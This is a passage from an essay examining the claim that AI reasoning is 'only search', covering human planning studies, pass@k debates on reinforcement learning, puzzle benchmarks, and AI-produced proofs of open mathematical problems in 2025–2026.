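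This work encouraged the view that experts differ from beginners mainly in what they recognise rather than in how far they search. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues tested that view in 2023 with a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board. The game is easy to learn but has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Van Opheusden's team fitted a search model to people's moves and estimated how far each player looked ahead. Stronger players looked further, and people planned more deeply as they gained experience. Experts were also better at remembering positions, so the finding adds to Chase and Simon's account without overturning it.

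These depths are estimates from a model, since nobody can observe a player's search tree. But *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that this kind of model describes people's choices well both in the laboratory and online, though it leaves room for improvement. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) represents expert players with a closely related model. With settings estimated from experienced players, that model expands its search tree 636 times and looks about five moves ahead. For people new to a game, the paper proposes a much shallower search with simpler judgments about who is winning. In this game, at least, people learn to search more as they become experts.

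## Experiments on reasoning models

Graepel complained that language models do not search. People who raise a newer form of the "only search" objection accept that reasoning models search, but say that training has only made the search more efficient. Developers start from a base model, which has mostly learned to continue text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the correct ones more likely. The objectors argue that this adds no new ability and only helps the model find answers that its base model could already reach if sampled enough times.

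*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view. The view combines a mechanism claim with a ceiling claim, since it implies that a trained model will fail on any problem its base model cannot solve in a large number of tries. Researchers can test this by sampling from both models and counting how many problems each one solves.

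The training method gives some reason to expect such a limit. In GRPO, a popular version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. Its score is

(reward − average reward in the batch) / standard deviation of the batch.

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of the others. If all eight are wrong, every answer matches the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of batches. But training on easier problems may improve the model's chances on this one, so the limit doesn't follow from the method alone.

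### Success over many tries

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, depends on the success rate per try. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it fails with probability 1 − p. Separate tries are independent, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
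| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. With two correct answers out of ten, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 64/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

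These averages can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% | 30% |
| Pass@7 | 52% | 50% |
| Pass@50 | 99% | 50% |

The crossing shows that the base model solves more of the problems if it gets at least seven tries. Training may still have added something, because the average can fall even when the trained model solves some problems that the base model can't. The result also depends on the number of tries. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited tries any base model would eventually write out every proof. The claim that the base model could already reach a solution is therefore not very informative without a stated number of tries.

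### Sampling needs a checker

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many problems a model can solve through repeated sampling alone. They allowed up to 10,000 independent tries at each mathematics or programming problem, and up to 250 at each real software bug.

| Model | Task | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
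| Gemma-2B | Programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |
| Eight Pythia models | Programming contests (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% (10,000 tries) |

The best system at the time fixed 43% of the software faults in one try, so a weaker model overtook it by trying more often. Repeated tries could also be cheaper. Five tries per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, while one try per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. But the Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved nothing in 10,000 tries. Repeated sampling depends on the guidance a model already has, and the Pythia models had too little for these problems.

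The scores are based on the assumption that somebody can pick out the correct answer. Tests can do this for software and Lean can for formal proofs, but ordinary mathematics problems have no such checker. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 tries and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried choosing the most common answer, or the one a separate scoring model rated highest. The biggest improvement from the extra 9,900 tries was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

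An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. If a model is right 1% of the time, 256 tries give about 2.6 correct answers and 253 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about 13 wrong answers, so only about one accepted answer in six is right. Real checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the software faults gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. The larger Llama model failed to match the official answer in 10,000 tries on only one school mathematics problem, and that official answer was wrong.

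The base model solves 92% of the problems when given 256 tries at each, but someone who has no way to check the answers cannot tell which try is right. A model that gives the right answer on the first try is far more useful to that person, even if it solves only problems that the base model could eventually have solved.

### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. They used six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming problems and two of problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given a few tries at each problem, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage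 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

The two models also tended to solve the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

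Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other problems from that collection and on a separate set called MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
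| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, the model solved nearly three times as many Omni-MATH test problems in one try as it had before training, but about 43 fewer in 256 tries. This supports the objection well. However, the claim in the paper's summary that base models consistently overtake trained ones is too strong. After 150 training steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries. So were the models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, though by 1.2 points at most.

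Their results for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, show that pass@k can detect new abilities. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore attributed the limit to the reinforcement learning of the time rather than to language models in general. They suggested that AlphaGo Zero could discover new strategies from random play because Go has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences. A language model has to start from what it learned in earlier training, and anything it tries far outside that is usually nonsense that earns no reward. They hoped that better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and gets feedback, would remove the limit.

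### Scoring the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and more tries give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues knew about this problem and read some of the answers themselves. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, they found at least one sound piece of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were five out of six and four out of six. Those samples are small, and one of the two base-model answers printed as examples of correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all of four given items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead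 of 905. The mistakes cancel when it subtracts, so it gets the right answer, 73.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another language model check each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

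The lead did not appear on every problem set. On two easier sets, the base model soon produced correct reasoning too, and on Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, which differed from the training problems. The checking model had only 8 billion parameters and sometimes produced contradictory output. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but its mistakes could still have favoured one model's writing style.

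They also prove that this kind of training makes correct reasoning more likely if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning gives the right result 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, so correct reasoning scores above average and flawed reasoning below it. The theorem assumes large batches and covers only the problems used in training. It is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claims because it concerns reasoning that the base model already produces some of the time.

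### Longer training and combined skills

In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that longer training expands what a model can do. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team saw new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged a loss at large k. Longer training can't be the whole remedy, since the model that Yue and colleagues followed lost more coverage the longer they trained it.

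Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. Each answer can be drawn as a tree whose shape shows which calculations feed into which. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and used tree shapes they had not seen in training. Some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

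*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that learned two mathematical skills separately, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

Some of this disagreement comes from what the models practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

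It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of them combined. Yuan and colleagues argue in a 2026 conference paper that models learn new skills by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found otherwise with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if the model had already seen two-part examples. Without those examples, it did nothing, even though the model could solve each part separately.

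Critics can fairly say that these models combined old skills without inventing new ones. But that is a much weaker claim about AI's limits, because much difficult work consists of combining known methods in the right order.

### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026 researchers had a better idea of which problems models learn to solve during training and which they lose the ability to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gain, so an average would hide both changes.

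A base model can fail a problem 256 times by bad luck. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a fresh batch of tries from the same model would solve some of these problems too. Luck is a poor explanation for another of the paper's results, in which training only on problems with no correct answers in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

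*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves. On these problems, training can settle on a common wrong answer before the model has produced enough correct ones to learn from. The paper proposes a method to preserve these rare correct answers, but does not claim that it finds solutions the base model lacks.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, defend the original view. They followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. They also trained probes to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's activations, and the probes worked about equally well at every stage. They conclude that the knowledge was in the model from the start. That is clearly true for most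 of the problems, but accuracy with 256 tries rose, and the objection predicts that it should stay level or fall. Training also barely improved this model, so there was little change for the probes to detect.

The distinction between sharpening old abilities and creating new ones also fails for long problems, where improving the individual steps can amount to a new ability to solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so making each step more reliable can make previously unreachable solutions reachable. In the 100-step proof described earlier, a guide that is right 90% of the time at each step has less than a 1% chance of finding the proof in 256 tries, while one that is right 99% of the time is almost certain to find it.

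The strong version of the objection, that reinforcement learning never takes a model beyond what its base model can do, now looks wrong. A weaker version has held up well: much of the gain from ordinary training comes from raising the probability of answers the base model could already reach, and careless training loses some of those answers. Engineers still build on this version. For example, *AGPO* (2026), a paper on mathematics and on the relevance of search advertisements at the retailer JD, starts from the finding of Yue and colleagues and tries to limit the losses.

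Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show how much of the later success on open mathematical problems came from base models. Even if all of it did, the objection would not have predicted the limits of what AI could solve. A critic would have to specify which problems the base model cannot solve to make that prediction.

### The Illusion of Thinking

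Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for the limits of reasoning models using four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

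The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that do not write out long reasoning. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models led, even when both kinds could use the same amount of computing on repeated tries. This differs from the result on MATH500, where the ordinary models matched them. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds. As the reasoning models neared that point they also began to write less, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. (A token is a short fragment of text.)

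Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The software developer Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, partly because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised several objections to these experiments. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures. Tiny error rates also add up over long lists of moves, so a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 without a mistake. Some models stopped early on purpose, writing that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead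 for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded.

The point about impossible puzzles is right, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The point about length is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the token limit left room for a 12-disk solution, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks. The test in which models wrote programs involved few trials, and because the program is a standard textbook exercise, a model could have written it from memory.

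Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the need for long answers by asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, however, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

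The paper calls reasoning models "stochastic, RL-tuned searchers in a discrete state space we barely understand". But the Tower of Hanoi results are hard to explain as a limit of search. Ten disks can form only 59,049 arrangements, and River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128, so a simple brute-force program can solve both almost instantly. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, the models had nothing left to search for, but they still failed at about the same point. They lacked the ability to carry out a long procedure without mistakes, which conventional programs have always had.

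Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses the Apple paper alongside successes that soon followed, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. The puzzle failures were real, but these successes show that a model's failure at a long mechanical task was a poor guide to how it would do on hard mathematics.

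### Easy questions about pictures

Models have also struggled with questions that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested them on 2,876 image questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, and found consistent weaknesses in visual perception. The questions range from reading text to following moving objects, and the designers tried to exclude any that a model could answer from background knowledge.

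More reasoning will not necessarily fix a mistake of this kind, because a model that misreads a clock can reason well from the wrong time. Sampling more answers helps only if the model sometimes reads the clock correctly. If its probability of answering correctly is zero, pass@k is zero for every k. KataGo had a similar problem when it misjudged a ring of stones, because its extra search relied on the same faulty judgment.

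The "only search" objection did not predict this weakness. Its best argument is the combinatorial explosion, which implies that machines should struggle most with problems that have many steps and many options at each step, and these questions have few of either. Dreyfus came closer with his argument about zeroing in, but he expected digital computers to play chess and Go badly because they lacked this ability, and they mastered both games long before they could reliably answer easy questions about pictures. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer still. In the 1980s he observed that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception of a one-year-old, and his reasons had nothing to do with search.

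## The reception of AI proofs in mathematics

Open mathematical problems should test the ceiling claim better than puzzles do, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody has written. This assumes that nobody has written one, and the first big announcement failed because someone already had.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site described a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil then deleted his post.

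The sceptics were right, and they could prove it by pointing to the papers. But GPT-5 had retrieved answers from those papers rather than generating candidates and testing them. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician, but it doesn't show whether the model can prove a theorem. The episode also gave people a good reason to distrust the next announcement.

### The unit distance problem

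The next big claim about an Erdős problem came in May 2026, and this time the literature contained no solution. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the maximum is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), which means that for any exponent above 1, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

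An internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. It constructed sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10^-38. This is a tiny improvement on n, since n^ε does not reach 2 until n has about 3 × 10^37 digits. No program could find such a set by placing points and measuring distances. The model instead used advanced results from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Soon afterwards a human mathematician, Will Sawin, improved the construction, raising the exponent to about 1.014.

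Schneier on Security argued in August that an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but nobody with that background was looking because most people were trying to prove the conjecture. That is plausible, but it credits the model with broad knowledge and a good choice of direction rather than brute force. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats an unconfirmed figure that a later OpenAI model solved the problem in about 48% of single attempts. At that rate, three attempts would produce at least one solution 86% of the time. However, the solution was public by then, and the model may have seen it.

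### The Jacobian counterexample

The conjecture that Claude Fable refuted in July is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, its inverse, undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Smithsonian Magazine describes Claude's counterexample as a three-dimensional map that has a constant determinant but sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The conjecture may still be true in two dimensions.

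Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the result in a casual post, from which Monash Lens took the title *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Fortune (2026) described mathematicians' reaction as a familiar mixture of dread and amazement.

A brute-force search for this counterexample would have a great many polynomial maps to test, although the result was the most natural candidate for a brute-force explanation because a counterexample is a single object. Three polynomials of degree at most 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps.

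Terence Tao thought brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found the map, but benn reports him as saying that it could not have. benn also quotes some of Tao's questions about the result, which suggest why he thought so. Tao could see why the determinant of a related five-dimensional map came to a single simple term, and he wanted to know why it still did after the map was reduced to three dimensions. A blind search would have no particular reason to find a map with so much structure. A search restricted to structured maps might find one, but choosing the structure would have been much of the achievement.

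### Ten results in August

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and nobody had known whether every group is sofic. Another solution was about Ramsey numbers. Suppose every two people at a party are joined by a line in one of k colours. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of people for which some three must be joined by lines of a single colour. For two colours it is six. The model proved that this number grows faster than any exponential in k.

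In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get these ten solutions. He didn't know how well informed his source was. If the rumour was true, the success rate was about 2%, and a critic could fairly call the model unreliable. But the success rate doesn't show how the model found the ten proofs. Trying 500 different problems is a search for problems the model can solve, and failing at the rest does not make these ten easier.

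### Gowers on search and pruning

A few days later the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers published *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), a careful account of AI mathematics as search. He began by noting that nearly all the most famous AI results so far were counterexamples, and asked why.

Gowers rejected the simple answer that AI is good at proving that something exists. Almost every proof involves looking for something that exists, such as an intermediate property that connects what mathematicians know with what they want to prove. Whether a result counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers had once worked on another form of the Ramsey problem, which asks how few triangle-free networks can cover all the links between n points. An easy method uses about log₂ n networks and a better one uses 2 log₅ n, which for 625 points means eight instead of ten. He had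 been trying to improve on this, so he saw OpenAI's result as an example of something he weakly expected, while people who had expected the Ramsey numbers to grow exponentially saw a counterexample. This poses a problem for any claim about AI's limits that rests on a statement's logical form, as Dean and Naibo's partly did.

Gowers thought this was because language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. He therefore expected them to do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He expected people to do better on problems that require thinking more and more deeply until the solution appears. In support, he said that experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, but then realised that the approach was not very novel and that a specialist with the right small hint could have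 found it.

In his view, people have a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which lets them prune most of the search tree. Models seemed to have less of it. ChatGPT would often tell him that it had not solved a problem but had reduced it to a narrower question, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He listed eight ways to look for an example and expected models to be good at several, such as trying standard examples or picking one at random. He was less sure about methods that depend on judging progress, such as working out what is wrong with one guess and using that to make the next.

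He also gave two reasons why larger models might not acquire this judgement. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models have few examples of good and bad directions to learn from. And a model with enough compute to search inefficiently is under little pressure to learn to prune its search. He suggested that the combinatorial explosion might be coming but not yet apparent.

Gowers expected that if people kept an advantage anywhere, it would be on problems whose search tree is both deep and heavily branching. A rough calculation shows why depth matters. Suppose that, on average, a person's judgement leaves 1.2 options open at each step and a machine's leaves 1.8, but the machine works a million times faster.

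| Steps in the proof | Lines the person examines | Lines the machine examines | Machine's time compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 357 | 1/17,000 |
| 30 | 237 | 46 million | about 1/5 |
| 60 | 56,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 37,000 times as long |

The machine does better on proofs of up to 34 steps, and the person does better on longer ones. The numbers are invented, and the person's advantage disappears if the machine learns to prune as well as the person does.

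Gowers also said he would be convinced that models had overcome this obstacle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem. FunSearch set its record on a specific case of this problem, which concerns a grid that is three positions wide in each of n dimensions. The 2016 proof lowered the upper limit on the size of a cap set from slightly less than 3^n to about 2.76^n. It used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it. He wanted to see models produce methods that were new, hard to find by accident, and natural in hindsight.

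This version of the objection is much better than most because it names a kind of task, explains why machines should find it hard, and describes evidence that would count against it. Gowers thought models would probably succeed quite soon. That month, Schneier on Security similarly described AI systems as strong at "searching and recombining existing ideas" but weak at building deep new theory, and guessed that this would change sooner rather than later.

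The weakness of Gowers's account is that nobody can measure the depth of a problem's search tree before the problem is solved, and measuring it afterwards is not much easier. A model that seems to have produced a deep idea may have adapted it from a paper. Gowers saw this difficulty and suggested testing weaker models partly shielded from the mathematical literature.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

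On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts that this is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, disclosed that the company had begun training the model only on 28 August. By the time of publication, the model had also solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

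The announcement set off what De Toffoli and Duede call a heated dispute about how much people and AI had each contributed. This kind of dispute can make the machine's achievement look smaller, but for a different reason than the "only search" objection. If people supplied the decisive ideas, they ruled out many possibilities and left the machine an easier search, whereas a machine that only searched had to get through the possibilities without such ideas. Critics who made both complaints about the same proof would need to explain where the guidance came from.

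### The 372 results of October

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. It had consulted an independent advisory group that included Gowers. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted what the release contained.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a released result | 372 |
| Solved completely, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
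| Solved in special cases | another 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Results released with prompts and a summary of the model's attempts | 10 |

These figures show more clearly than anything published earlier how much the model searched. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, and contrast it with the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

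Twenty million tokens is enough for 2,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If the model dropped most ideas after 500 tokens, it could have considered 40,000. EQP needed millions of attempts for the Robbins problem, a far narrower task. Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, says that companies have worked out how to "brute force" proofs by having chatbots try "infinite combinations" of existing mathematics. That cannot be right for most of the October results. The model certainly tried things that failed, but it can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

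A sceptic can still point out that the model produced a result for only about 9% of the problems it attempted, and a complete solution for about 6%. The release's most striking result in number theory also did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computing than average.

That result was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip one unit wide. Until October, nobody had ruled them out of any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that none lie within an eighth of a unit of either edge, so the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^24 that is 10^21, whereas the full hypothesis would give an error of about 10^12.

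Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Yet the proof's main contribution, according to the paper, is to make two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer similarly found one of his own techniques, replacing a geometric object with one from a different field, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

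Gowers and Schneier on Security had both said that models were good at recombining known ideas, and these cases support that view. Neither had shown how far recombination can go, and here it reached a theorem that an expert had considered science fiction. There is less support for the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, since about four-fifths of the October results were not counterexamples.

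### The Unique Games Conjecture

The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game is a list of conditions, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment meets every condition, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. But Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT, to tell games in which some assignment meets nearly all the conditions from games in which every assignment fails nearly all of them. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, it is also NP-hard to get answers even slightly better than those of a standard method.

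Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing a value out at length so that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. The "long code", for example, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value, so a value with ten possibilities needs 1,024 symbols. Moshkovitz reported that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She described it as "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the later "short code". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

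This meets part of Gowers's standard. Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the problem, found the central idea new and very strange, and it does not sound like something a model would find by chance. But she did not find it natural, and she still thought there might be a proof using a different code that she did consider natural. She was also writing on the night of the release, before anyone had understood the proof, and the cap set method's reputation took time to develop too.

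A defender of Gowers could say that the strangeness is to be expected from a searcher with poor judgment about where to look, since it would explore constructions that a person with good taste would discard. If so, taste had led people away from a branch that contained a proof. Something similar happened with the unit distance problem, where most experts spent decades trying to prove a false statement. Pruning makes a deep search possible, but it also removes some solutions, and Gowers says little about this loss.

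### Riemann and Valiant

The Riemann proof of 20 November fits Gowers's account better in one respect, because Alpöge steered the search and so did some of the pruning himself. A commenter on Aaronson's post about the proof linked to a hurried announcement suggesting that a person might have proved the hypothesis months earlier in 2% of the pages. If that proof holds up, it will be good evidence that people still find shorter proofs.

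Another famous proof came three days after the Riemann announcement. It concerned the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. For a table with a and b above c and d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in its signs. Fast methods exist for calculating determinants, but the best known method for permanents takes about 2^n steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

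Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. For large enough n, this is bigger than any fixed power n^k, which equals e^(k log n), because (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker, but it also outgrows every fixed power of n.

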